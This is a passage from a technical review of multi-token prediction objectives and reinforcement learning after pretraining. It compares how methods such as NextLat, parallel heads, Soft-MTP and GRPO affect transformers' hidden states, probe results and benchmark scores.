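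The table has no error bars. In the original study, the standard error for the random-walk model at this detour rate was four percentage points. If the new test is similar in size, the ten-point advantage of parallel heads and NextLat over next-token training is probably real, and JTP's two-point advantage could be due to chance.

### An update rule that outlasts the transformer

NextLat's dynamics model can be tested without the transformer. Teoh and colleagues used a task whose 60 possible states are the even permutations of five objects. Each token is a permutation, and the model must output the combined result of all the permutations so far. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 tokens and tested them on sequences of 36.

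The transformers failed at 36 tokens, including one trained at that length, as theory predicts for networks with so few layers. But the dynamics model was right more than 95% of the time at 36 tokens, starting from the transformer's hidden state after the first token and updating that state by itself. It had 2.6 million parameters, compared with the transformer's 6.4 million.

The dynamics model had trained only on single steps, with no token predictions in its loss. Its success suggests that the transformer's hidden states encoded the current arrangement in a form that a reusable rule could update, even though the transformer itself couldn't follow the rule for long. Ordinary generation discards the dynamics model, so a NextLat transformer doesn't have this ability when generating text.

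### How a shared future pulls two histories together

In the taxi data, many routes lead to the same corner, and a model with a good map would represent them the same way. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) explains why multi-token prediction encourages this and why it can also merge places that should stay separate.

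Suppose two histories have hidden states $h_1$ and $h_2$, different next tokens, and the same token three steps ahead. The next-token loss pushes the two hidden states towards different outputs, which keeps them apart. An extra head for the third step has to produce the same token from both, through the same layers, and so pushes them towards each other. In their analysis, the squared distance between the states changes during training at a rate of roughly

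$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\|h_1-h_2\|^2 \approx -2\eta\,(h_1-h_2)^\top K S\,(h_1-h_2).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $S$ describes how sharply the extra loss curves as the hidden state changes, and $K$ describes how a parameter update moves the hidden states. The paper shows that $KS$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the two states converge in the long run, though the distance between them isn't guaranteed to shrink at every moment.

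The derivation assumes that the network is nearly linear and that the two hidden states are already close. A related theorem, on how training on one history changes the other's next-token odds, also assumes that the gradients from the two histories align, which comes close to assuming the result. The theory is best read as describing a pressure, and the experiments show how strong that pressure is.

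The clearest demonstration has five states and two training paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. The model is linear. A matrix $W^B$ maps each state to scores for the next one, and a second matrix $W^T$ maps those to scores for the state after that. The score for reaching E two steps after A is

$$\text{score}(E \mid A) = W^T_{EC}\,W^B_{CA} + W^T_{ED}\,W^B_{DA} + \dots$$

The model learns from the path starting at B that D leads to E, which makes $W^T_{ED}$ positive. Raising $W^B_{DA}$ then also raises the score for E after A, so the two-step loss strengthens the step from A to D, although that step never occurs in the data. Zhong and colleagues found this in the trained weights, along with a strengthened step from B to C. With next-token training alone, the model learned only the steps it had seen.

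### Similar hidden states and illegal steps

The same pressure appears in transformers. Zhong and colleagues trained six-layer models to find routes on 100-node graphs, some random and some resembling street networks. They compared pairs of hidden states from histories that had different next tokens but the same token $k$ steps ahead. The table gives the cosine similarity of these pairs on a random graph, minus that of randomly chosen pairs.

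| Tokens predicted in training | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.171 |

Similarity jumps once the training horizon reaches the shared token, as the theory predicts. The street network shows the same pattern.

Whether this makes a better map depends on which histories merge. Zhong and colleagues compared histories that shared a goal and were about to reach the same node with histories that shared only the goal. In the next table, the first two numeric columns should differ as much as possible, and the last row for each graph includes the remedy they propose.

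| Graph | Training | Same goal, same node | Same goal, different node | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 token | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Random | 4 tokens | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Random | 4 tokens with remedy | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Street | 1 token | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Street | 4 tokens | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Street | 4 tokens with remedy | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The researchers conclude that histories merge mainly when they lead to the same place. The results on the street network support this, since the gap in similarity between same-node and different-node pairs of histories grows from 0.13 to 0.20 with the longer horizon. On the random graph, however, the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.14 because similarity rises more for different-node pairs than for same-node pairs.

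Longer horizons also made illegal steps more likely. On the random graph, the total probability of legal steps fell from 0.995 with next-token training to 0.985 with four-token training. At those rates, a model that sampled 20 steps would avoid illegal ones about 90% of the time with next-token training and 74% with four-token training. Zhong and colleagues call such errors structural hallucinations, meaning shortcuts toward the right future through a connection that doesn't exist. They also found that the probability of single illegal steps that share a future token with a legal one rose about fourfold but stayed near one in 10,000, so most of the lost probability went to other illegal steps.

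### Anchoring the prediction to the real path

The proposed remedy, latent semantic enhancement, keeps the extra heads and adds two losses. The first pulls the vector that a head uses to predict the token $k$ steps ahead towards the hidden state that the model computes just before that token. The model computes this hidden state with the true steps in between as input, so it reflects a legal path. The second loss pulls the same vector towards the embedding of the target token.

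This method resembles NextLat, but NextLat's dynamics model receives the true next token, while these heads predict a later hidden state without receiving the tokens in between. As with a learned summary of the future, their best prediction is an average over the possible hidden states. Histories with different futures can have the same average, so the method lacks NextLat's belief-state guarantee.

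On the random graph, the remedy raised the probability of legal steps to 0.990, closing half the gap to the next-token level. The next test used Manhattan taxi rides, with training on the shortest routes. Here random legal turns replaced only 1% of the model's choices in the detour test. Similarity is the cosine similarity between hidden states after two routes to the same intersection with the same destination.

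| Training | Similarity | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.693 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| 4 tokens | 0.722 | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.195 | 70.8% |
| 8 tokens | 0.820 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| 4 tokens with remedy | 0.791 | 0.135 | 0.327 | 0.213 | 72.7% |
| 8 tokens with remedy | 0.851 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

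With parallel heads alone, hidden states for the same place became more alike, but the gain in compression was within the reported uncertainty of about 0.01 per score. Distinction precision fell by several times its uncertainty. In this test, the longer horizon made it harder for the model to tell places apart without clearly making it treat equivalent routes alike. The remedy improved compression at both horizons, and it recovered about half of the lost distinction precision at four tokens but none at eight.

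The trade-off may be especially severe in navigation data. The targets are compass directions, so two unrelated corners will often share the turn three steps ahead, and the extra loss then pulls their representations together. Ordinary text has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, so a shared rare word should be better evidence that two contexts have something in common, though frequent words such as "the" would still link unrelated contexts. Zhong and colleagues tested only navigation, so whether multi-token prediction merges the wrong contexts in natural language is an open question.

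## Language models pretrained to look further ahead

To test whether the effects seen in puzzles and street maps carry over to natural text, some researchers trained matched language models on different objectives and fitted probes to their hidden states, while others compared the prediction loss and benchmark scores of larger models. Extra heads that predict later tokens usually make the next few tokens easier to read from a hidden state, but they slightly worsen next-token prediction. Benchmark gains are most consistent on code and least consistent on multiple-choice questions.

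### Twenty probes on frozen story models

Teoh and colleagues made the most direct comparison of hidden states, using TinyStories. They trained eight-layer transformers on 2.7 million stories with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. One model was trained on ordinary next-token prediction. The others were a Belief State Transformer and models trained with parallel heads, JTP or NextLat, each with a horizon of one or eight tokens beyond the next. They then froze every model and fitted 20 linear probes to its hidden states, one for each distance from 1 to 20 tokens ahead. They compared each probe's loss with the loss of the probe for the same distance on the ordinary model.

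Probes were clearly worse at predicting the next token from the Belief State Transformer, and from the models with parallel heads or JTP, than from the ordinary model. The probes on parallel heads and JTP also got worse quickly as the target moved further ahead. Probes on NextLat matched those on the ordinary model at one step and did best at long range, whichever horizon NextLat was trained with.

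The long-range gain from a one-step loss fits the theorem that NextLat needs only one step, as do experiments that removed parts of the loss. At a horizon of one, training only to predict the next hidden state gave better readings 20 tokens ahead than training with the full loss, but at a horizon of eight, the full loss did better.

For the models with parallel heads, the probes read the output of the shared network, before it splits into heads. They skip the next-token head's own transformer layer, so some of the apparent harm to next-token probing may come from where the probes read. The results also provide little evidence about whether the models use the information the probes find, because NextLat's probes read the final hidden state, which no later position can attend to.

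### The same test on web text

*LightMTP*, by Czinczoll and colleagues, reports a similar comparison on models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational content. Even with parallel heads, these models predict the next token straight from the layer the probes read, so the probes no longer skip any layers.

The researchers compared ordinary training with two kinds of parallel head (a transformer layer or a single linear map), DeepSeek's chained modules, learned future summaries, and LightMTP. They trained five ordinary models and three of each other kind, most with a horizon of four. LightMTP predicts the model's own future hidden states, taken from layer 16 of 24, without access to the tokens in between.

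The probes again showed a trade-off, with most look-ahead objectives making later tokens easier to read from the hidden state and the next token harder. Linear heads had the largest advantage from two to five tokens ahead, but this faded with distance, and from 12 tokens on they did worse than ordinary training. This may be because the extra losses fill the hidden state with details about the next few tokens, leaving less room for information that stays useful longer.

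The table compares the same models on ordinary language tasks. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires the wider context. The last column averages 22 benchmarks.

| Training | Perplexity per byte, web text | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Average score |
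|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 1.683 | 16.00 | 40.43 |
| Parallel transformer heads | 1.712 | 18.66 | 39.31 |
| Parallel linear heads | 1.698 | 18.13 | 39.89 |
| Chained modules | 1.762 | 31.49 | 35.81 |
| Learned future summary | 1.685 | 15.57 | 40.25 |
| LightMTP, next four hidden states | 1.683 | 16.35 | 40.30 |
| The same with a variance penalty | 1.689 | 16.84 | 40.18 |

The three methods that predict tokens did worse than ordinary training in every column, although they trained on 12% to 21% more text to compensate for their extra parameters. The result for chained modules probably understates how well DeepSeek's method works, because the experimenters used three modules at full weight, while DeepSeek-V3 used one, with a weight that started at 0.3 and fell to 0.1. The three runs also differed widely.

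Czinczoll and colleagues summarise the trade-off by dividing the increase in next-token loss by the gain in accuracy on later tokens. This ratio is about a hundred times higher for chained modules and future summaries than for the best version of LightMTP. It exaggerates the difference, because LightMTP's next-token loss hardly changed, which makes its ratio tiny. Future summaries have about the same ratio as chained modules, even though their perplexity on web text was almost the same as with ordinary training.

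The last row of the table shows the effect of the variance penalty, which discourages the model from giving every position a similar hidden state. With the penalty, probes decoded later tokens from the hidden states more accurately, but the model's own predictions got worse. Better probe accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better language model.

### What the extra objectives cost at 1.3 billion parameters

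Gloeckle and colleagues introduced parallel heads to large language models in 2024. They saw gains mainly on code and little change on multiple-choice questions, and the heads reduced the performance of models below roughly 3 billion parameters. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* also describes the method's benefit to smaller models as limited.

Teoh and colleagues tested this with 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The accuracy column shows the average over eight benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

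| Objective | Tokens beyond the next | Perplexity, web text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | – | 10.52 | 58.82 |
| Parallel heads | 1 | 10.90 | 58.73 |
| Parallel heads | 2 | 11.00 | 58.69 |
| Parallel heads | 4 | 11.10 | 58.48 |
| JTP | 1 | 11.08 | 58.83 |
| JTP | 2 | 11.18 | 58.63 |
| JTP | 4 | 11.29 | 58.76 |
| NextLat | 1 | 10.83 | 58.79 |
| NextLat | 2 | 10.88 | 59.21 |

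All the look-ahead objectives made next-token prediction worse, and longer horizons made it worse than shorter ones. Parallel heads that predicted one or two extra tokens raised the loss by 0.035 to 0.045, and NextLat raised it by 0.029 to 0.034. For comparison, among the next-token models in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, which also trained on FineWeb-Edu, the one with 1.2 billion parameters had a loss 0.079 lower than the one with 689 million. NextLat matched the ordinary model's next-token reading on children's stories, but on web text it was only slightly better than parallel heads.

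Some of this drawback comes from the weight of the extra loss. Tuning every method would have taken too much compute at this scale, so the experimenters gave all the extra losses the same weight as the next-token loss.

The differences in accuracy are too small to rank the objectives. NextLat with two steps scored 0.39 points above the ordinary model on average, with gains on five benchmarks and losses on three. Each row comes from one training run. In the LightMTP experiments, five ordinary models that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.68 points on a similar average.

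A test of generation speed gives better evidence about NextLat's hidden states. The dynamics model drafts several tokens from one hidden state, and the main model checks them. With two-step training, the main model accepted on average 4.6 drafted tokens on Wikipedia, 4.9 on books, 3.9 on mathematics and 2.8 on code. The dynamics model has no other access to the earlier text, so the hidden state must contain enough information to continue the text beyond the two steps used in training. Many of the accepted tokens may be easy to predict, such as the rest of a common phrase. Parallel heads with a horizon of four did better on code, with 3.7 accepted tokens.

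### Why extra heads harm the next token

*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* traces part of the harm to the residual, the noisy part of the extra heads' gradient that remains after removing the pull towards the model's own later prediction.

Teoh measured both parts in models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters and three chained modules. He computed each part on 256 small batches and calculated its signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance around it. The ratio was 4.1 times lower for the residual than for the other part in the smallest model, and 4.6 times lower in the largest. Yet the residual made up about 80% of the extra gradient that reached the shared network. Moving the final hidden state a small step along the residual raised the next-token loss, while a step along the other part lowered it.

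Noise should make up a larger share of the residual as models scale, because a larger model's later predictions contain less error to learn from, but the randomness of the sampled token remains.

The remedy, Soft-MTP, keeps only the useful part. A direct way to do this would be to compare the two probability distributions, but that needs a lot of memory. Soft-MTP instead changes the hidden state that enters the next-token loss. Let $\tilde h_t^{[k]}$ be the hidden state of the head that predicts $x_{t+k+1}$ from position $t$, and let $h_{t+k}$ be the ordinary hidden state that predicts the same token. During training, the method replaces $h_{t+k}$ with

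$$h_{t+k} + \mathrm{sg}\big[\tilde h_t^{[k]}\big] - \tilde h_t^{[k]}.$$

The last two terms cancel, so the prediction stays the same, but the gradient changes because only the final term passes it on. The next-token loss now sends the gradient $-W^\top(q-x)$ to the head, where $q$ is the later prediction, $x$ marks the true token and $W$ holds the output vectors. The head's own loss sends $W^\top(p-x)$, where $p$ is the head's prediction. The two add up to $W^\top(p-q)$, which is the part of the gradient worth keeping, and this takes almost no extra computation.

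The next table gives the increase in next-token loss over an ordinary model of the same size, calculated from the published perplexities.

| Parameters | Standard multi-token training | Soft-MTP | Share of the harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 0.048 | 0.046 | 4% |
| 332 million | 0.040 | 0.036 | 9% |
| 689 million | 0.034 | 0.024 | 28% |
| 1.2 billion | 0.030 | 0.016 | 47% |

Standard multi-token training harmed larger models less, and Soft-MTP removed a larger share of the remaining harm as models grew. Even at 1.2 billion parameters, Soft-MTP left about half the harm, so the noisy residual can't be the whole explanation. The rest may come from competition for space in the hidden state, or from giving the extra loss as much weight as the main one.

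Teoh also measured how many directions of the final hidden state have a real effect on the output scores, using the effective rank of the output vectors combined with the scaling applied just before them. The effective rank was 496 for the ordinary model, 131 with standard multi-token training and 437 with Soft-MTP. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the internals of matched language models, and it shows that the extra loss can reshape the part of the network that turns hidden states into words. Lower rank went with worse predictions, so here, as in the taxi experiments, compactness does not guarantee quality.

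### Future summaries at 3 and 8 billion parameters

Mahajan and colleagues trained larger models, some with 3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens and others with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The text included a lot of code and mathematics. Each look-ahead model had one extra head, to keep the comparison simple. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models, in percent. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and MBPP and HumanEval+ test Python programming. A mathematics or code problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is right.

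| Benchmark | Next-token | Parallel head | Chained module | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 42.6 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| MBPP | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

All three look-ahead objectives beat next-token training on both programming tests. In mathematics, the parallel head did worse than next-token training, and the learned summary did about the same. Results varied most on ARC, from a five-point gain for the learned summary to a ten-point loss for the chained module.

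The learned summary scored best or tied for best on five of the six tests but required roughly twice the training computation. Mahajan and colleagues argue that this is worthwhile when text is scarcer than computation. They did not test next-token training with the same amount of computation.

The reported uncertainty probably leaves out differences between training runs. Most ARC scores have a standard error of exactly 0.000 over three seeds, and three separately trained models would almost never agree so closely. The seeds most likely affected only how the finished models sampled their answers.

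At 3 billion parameters, all the models scored between 24% and 30% on ARC. Most of its questions have four options, so these scores are close to chance. The chained module scored highest on code, and the learned summary scored highest only on GSM8K, with 43.6% against 41.0% for next-token training.

The choice of target matters as much as how far ahead it is. When an 8-billion-parameter model's extra head predicted a token chosen at random from a window of upcoming text, GSM8K accuracy fell from 63.9% to 59.8% as the window widened from 4 to 32 tokens. Predicting which tokens would occur anywhere in the next 100 gave 71.4%, close to the 71.6% from ordinary next-token training, but lowered the ARC-Easy score by more than five points.

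An artificial task illustrates why more of the future isn't always better. Each text consists of unrelated groups, and each group lists three child nodes and then their parent. Knowing the parent early makes the other children easier to predict, but the remaining groups are irrelevant. A bag-of-words target sped up learning only when there were six or fewer groups. The learned summary kept its advantage with more groups because it comes from a model that had to pick out what helps predict the next token. Ordinary training also solved the task eventually, so looking ahead affected only how fast the models learned here.

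The theorems about belief states don't predict this ranking. Learned summaries failed to guarantee a distinction between histories in all three small languages, yet they did better than chained modules on every test at 8 billion parameters. The benchmark results of trained models evidently depend on different things than the guarantees for perfect models do.

### What a better score says about features

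If two models differ only in a training loss and both generate text without the extra heads, any difference in their scores must come from the shared parameters. After pretraining, Teoh discarded the extra heads and continued training all his 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens of Python code, using only the next-token loss. With 64 attempts per problem, the ordinary model solved 39.0% of HumanEval's programming problems, the standard multi-token model 40.9% and the Soft-MTP model 43.9%. The benefit of the extra pretraining loss thus remained after this further training.

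HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap between 39.0% and 43.9% is eight problems. Teoh also reported the best result from ten sampling temperatures for each model, so every score partly reflects luck.

Even a reliable gain in score wouldn't show which features produced it. The extra loss may have built features that serve later tokens, as pre-caching does. It may also have helped the model learn ordinary next-token features from less text, or made it less prone to overfitting. Telling these explanations apart requires finding particular features in both models and changing them to see what happens.

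The gains on code fit what Rofin and colleagues found in Gemma 2, where many of the features that mainly affect tokens beyond the next one concern the structure of programs. To test whether look-ahead training helps with such structure, Czinczoll and colleagues counted errors in failed programs such as using a library without importing it, or defining a variable called "divisor" and then writing "dividor" a few tokens later. These errors made up 13.8% of failures for the ordinary models and between 10.5% and 12.5% for the look-ahead models in the detailed breakdown. The standard deviation across the ordinary models was 5.5 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

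The result was clearer on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Ordinary models solved 46.4% of problems with unfamiliar targets, while models trained with linear heads to predict eight tokens solved 58.9%. The researchers also checked after every equation whether the target was still reachable with the remaining numbers. The look-ahead models kept it reachable more often, so they were better at the early steps as well as the final arithmetic. Training on web text with a four-token version of the same method lowered the average benchmark score. Every Countdown example requires planning, but most sentences on a web page require little, so the harm to next-token prediction matters more there.

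Neither probe study examined which properties of the text are represented in the extra information about later tokens, and Teoh and colleagues leave the structure of NextLat's representations as an open question. A more informative comparison would look in matched models for the same features, such as whether a bracket is open or which character is speaking, and measure whether each model uses them to predict the next token or later ones.

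### Heads added after pretraining

Many models with multi-token heads were not pretrained with this objective. *AdaMTP* (2026) describes the common practice of attaching heads to a finished model and then fine-tuning it, which takes far less compute. Results from such models provide little evidence about what models learn from the objective during pretraining.

This applies to Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, despite the title. They study models that write in blocks of several tokens and ask how uncertainty adds up across the blocks. Their measure is the difference between two totals. One adds up the uncertainty about each block of the correct answer separately, given the question and the model's output for that block. The other is the uncertainty about the whole answer at once. When the model generates without seeing the correct answer,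 they prove that this gap equals

$$\Delta = \sum_{m} I\big(T_m;\, T_{<m} \mid X\big),$$

where $X$ is the question, $T_m$ is block $m$ of the correct answer, and $I$ measures how much the earlier blocks reveal about it.

Suppose the correct answer is AA or BB with equal probability, and each block is one letter. Each letter on its own has one bit of uncertainty, for a total of two bits, but the whole answer has only one. This one-bit gap is the same for any model because the formula doesn't include the model's parameters. The "information loss" therefore depends on the text and how it is split into blocks, and it doesn't mean that the hidden states have lost anything.

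When a model makes a mistake in one block, it has to continue from faulty text. Jiang and colleagues propose Dual-MTP to reduce this problem. It trains the heads to predict the same tokens twice, once from the full context and once with random parts of it hidden, so that they depend less on any one earlier token. The method was tested on five existing models of up to 8 billion parameters, using six tasks. For four of the five models, the average score was higher than with ordinary multi-token fine-tuning, by up to 2.5 points. On MATH, though, only one model improved. Training on the hidden-context loss alone reduced accuracy in mathematics almost to zero.

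### Released models and the case for speed

DeepSeek-V3 brought multi-token prediction to very large pretraining runs in 2024, and many developers of open-weight models followed. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* lists Qwen3, GLM-4.5, LongCat-Flash, Ling and Nemotron 3 from 2025, and GLM-5, MiMo-V2-Flash, the MiniMax-M2 series, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 from 2026.

Teoh attributes this popularity to better results on tasks such as mathematics and code, and to faster generation through drafting. He considers speed more important. Speed also matters for reinforcement learning, where much of the computing time goes into generating answers. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia added a phase after pretraining that brings the heads' predictions closer to the main model's, so that the main model accepts more of their drafts. A change like this speeds up generation without requiring the main network to represent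 anything new.

The use of these heads therefore isn't evidence that developers found better representations. DeepSeek-V3 also predicts only one extra token and gives that loss a small weight, so its pretraining is a much milder intervention than the experiments with several heads at full weight. Both the benefits and the harm may be smaller in released models than in those experiments.

DeepSeek has since removed the objective from one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which relies instead on DSpark, a separate drafting network trained after pretraining. Teoh notes that nobody yet knows how well such networks work on a base model that was never trained to predict beyond the next token. Comparing matched base models trained with and without the objective could settle this. If a drafter of the same size did equally well on both, that would suggest that next-token training already leaves most of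 the information the drafter needs in the hidden states.

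## Reinforcement learning on whole answers

The pretraining objectives described so far all train a model on existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes an answer, and a program, a person or another model scores it, often only once it is complete. A math answer might earn a reward of 1 if the final number is right and 0 otherwise. The reward changes which next-token probabilities are best, and training can raise or lower the probability of an early token based on how the answer ends. Comparisons of models before and after RL suggest that it mostly reuses features the base model already had, but none of these comparisons fully separates the effect of the reward from other differences in training.

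### How the reward reaches an early token

Let $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ be the model's answer to a question $x$, and let $R(y)$ be its reward. Training tries to raise the average reward over the answers the model writes. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient of that average is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

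This is the policy gradient. The baseline $b$, such as the average reward for that question, reduces noise without changing the average gradient. Each term in the sum is a next-token gradient with the model's own token as the target. The factor in front is the same for every token, so a good ending raises the probability of the whole answer, including its first word. GRPO, the method used in most of the experiments below, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's.

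*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that shows the effect on one early token. The model has to multiply a list of numbers that are all 1 or −1. Some training answers are short and give only the product, while others are long and give every running product from left to right. For the list 1, −1, 1, 1, the short answer is −1 and the long one is 1, −1, −1, −1. A network easily learns each step of the long form. For a list of 50 numbers, it can't learn to give the product in one step from any reasonable amount of data, so its short answers are guesses.

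Suppose 20% of the training answers are long, and the model has just written a first token equal to the first number in the list. An accurate next-token predictor stops here with probability 2/3 and continues with probability 1/3. Stopping gives the right product half the time and continuing always does, so the average reward is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Subtracting this baseline gives continuing an average weight of +1/3 and stopping an average weight of −1/6. The policy gradient therefore makes the model more likely to continue at the second token, even though the product that earns the reward doesn't appear until the fiftieth. The later tokens of the long answer already have probabilities close to 1 and contribute almost no gradient.

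### A different ideal output

The ideal probability of continuing is 1/3 under next-token training, however long the horizon, but 1 with the reward. The proper-loss argument shows that a greedy and a far-sighted predictor agree on the next token, but it no longer applies once the reward is added. The model then gains by choosing a token that is unlikely in the training text.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the KL divergence. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, derive what the best next-token probabilities are in that case:

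$$q(k) \propto q^{\text{base}}(k)\, \exp\big(v(k)/\lambda\big),$$

where $v(k)$ is the chance that an answer succeeds after token $k$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In the multiplication example, the ideal probability of continuing is about 58% for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 79% for $\lambda = 0.25$.

Wang and colleagues prove that with a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline or penalty, the policy-gradient loss equals the next-token loss on the correct answers the model has just written. The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes from this new text, which can include solutions absent from the original data.

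Blocking gradients between positions, as in myopic training, would not stop an answer's ending from influencing the training of earlier tokens, because the reward multiplies each token's own loss. Attention also carries gradient back to earlier positions, so RL may strengthen pre-caching. The gradient-blocking and attribution experiments covered only next-token training, so they can't show how large this effect would be.

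Training on reward also reduces the variety of a model's answers. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to find paths in a 100-node graph. Policy gradient without the penalty reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the model came to write only one path for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued. The penalty preserved variety but limited training accuracy.

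The way rewards are assigned can determine whether the model learns the graph. Q-learning, an alternative to policy gradients, trains each token's score to estimate the reward that will follow. In a simplified one-layer model, Wang and colleagues prove that if every step earns a reward or penalty, the score for each next node converges to $A + R - 1$, where $A$ is 1 if an edge leads there and $R$ is 1 if the goal is reachable from there. The weights therefore come to encode the graph. If only complete paths earn a reward, all nodes other than the goal end up with the same score, and the model's accuracy collapses.

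Policy gradients still update one token at a time, although a reasoning step usually spans several. In *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat blocks of up to five tokens as one action. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 84.1% of HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 80.5% with PPO, a standard token-level method. The researchers compared scores but did not examine hidden states.

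### When reinforcement learning can find a skill

Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers on the multiplication task, using lists of 50 numbers and data in which a quarter of the answers were long. After next-token training on about 12.8 million sequences, the models were still right only half the time when they always chose the most probable token, because they stopped early. A few GRPO updates on 64 sequences each raised accuracy to 100% and lengthened the answers from one number to 50.

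Before RL, the models already wrote correct long answers about a quarter of the time when they sampled tokens, so RL only had to make these answers more frequent. For a simpler chain of linear models, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that each round of training on correct answers doubles the odds of a long one. The long answer becomes the most probable one once its share passes one third, so six rounds would be enough even if only 1% of the answers were long at the start.

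RL had far fewer long answers to reinforce when pretraining had not taught the model to write them. In some runs that switched to RL too early, answers grew longer without becoming reliably correct. On seven-digit multiplication with worked steps in only 10% of examples, the model never learned the steps from next-token training, and RL failed too.

Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, behaved similarly on school mathematics problems when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples had worked solutions. RL quickly matched fine-tuning on full solutions, then surpassed it, producing answers that no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the later gains to knowledge from pretraining. They didn't inspect hidden states, but if they are right, RL should leave most features in place and change when the model uses them.

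### Features before and after training

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this prediction. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each model with GRPO, using a reward for a correct final answer, and the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is next-token training on example answers. The example answers were correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

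To compare the results, they trained sparse crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the hidden states of two or more models at once and describes them with one shared dictionary of features. Every feature has a separate output vector for each model, $d_{\text{base}}$ and $d_{\text{tuned}}$, and the ratio

$$\frac{\|d_{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|d_{\text{base}}\|_1 + \|d_{\text{tuned}}\|_1}$$

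is 0.5 if both models use the feature equally and 1 if only the tuned model does.

Most features were near 0.5 after both SFT and RL. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and the model lost some of the base model's features. RL produced very few features at either extreme. The same contrast appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Shi and colleagues also tracked the 50 features most specific to the tuned model at five checkpoints during training. Under SFT, most of these features appeared early and stayed, while under RL the list changed almost completely between checkpoints until near the end. They interpret this turnover as a continuing search. But if RL creates hardly any model-specific features, the top 50 would be only slightly more specific than the rest, and small fluctuations could change which features make the list.

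They then looked for features that explain why the RL models also improved on questions outside mathematics, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions that only they had answered correctly. Amplifying the features let the base models answer 13% to 56% of the same questions.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the base models had answered all of these questions wrong and most of the tests are multiple-choice. If a disturbance of any kind makes a model change its wrong answer on a four-option question, it will pick the right one a third of the time by chance. Amplifying the same number of random features would be a suitable control, but Shi and colleagues don't report one.

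The two training runs differed in more than the objective. SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher than RL did, which could by itself produce more new features. The SFT model learned from another model's text, while the RL model learned from its own answers. Half of the crosscoder's training text was reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which probably resembles the SFT data more than it resembles the RL model's own writing. This may have made SFT features easier to find.

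Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, found a similar contrast in attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one mathematics dataset with SFT and with GRPO, and every 100 steps they identified the heads that most affected its output. SFT added many heads to this group, most of which stayed to the end. GRPO added a few that came and went as the reward fluctuated.

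In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by contrast, GRPO activated many more heads after step 500, in a pattern closer to that of SFT. Park and colleagues suggest that this model was weaker at mathematics and had to build more new circuitry. If so, how much existing circuitry RL reuses depends on what the base model can already do, as in the multiplication experiments.

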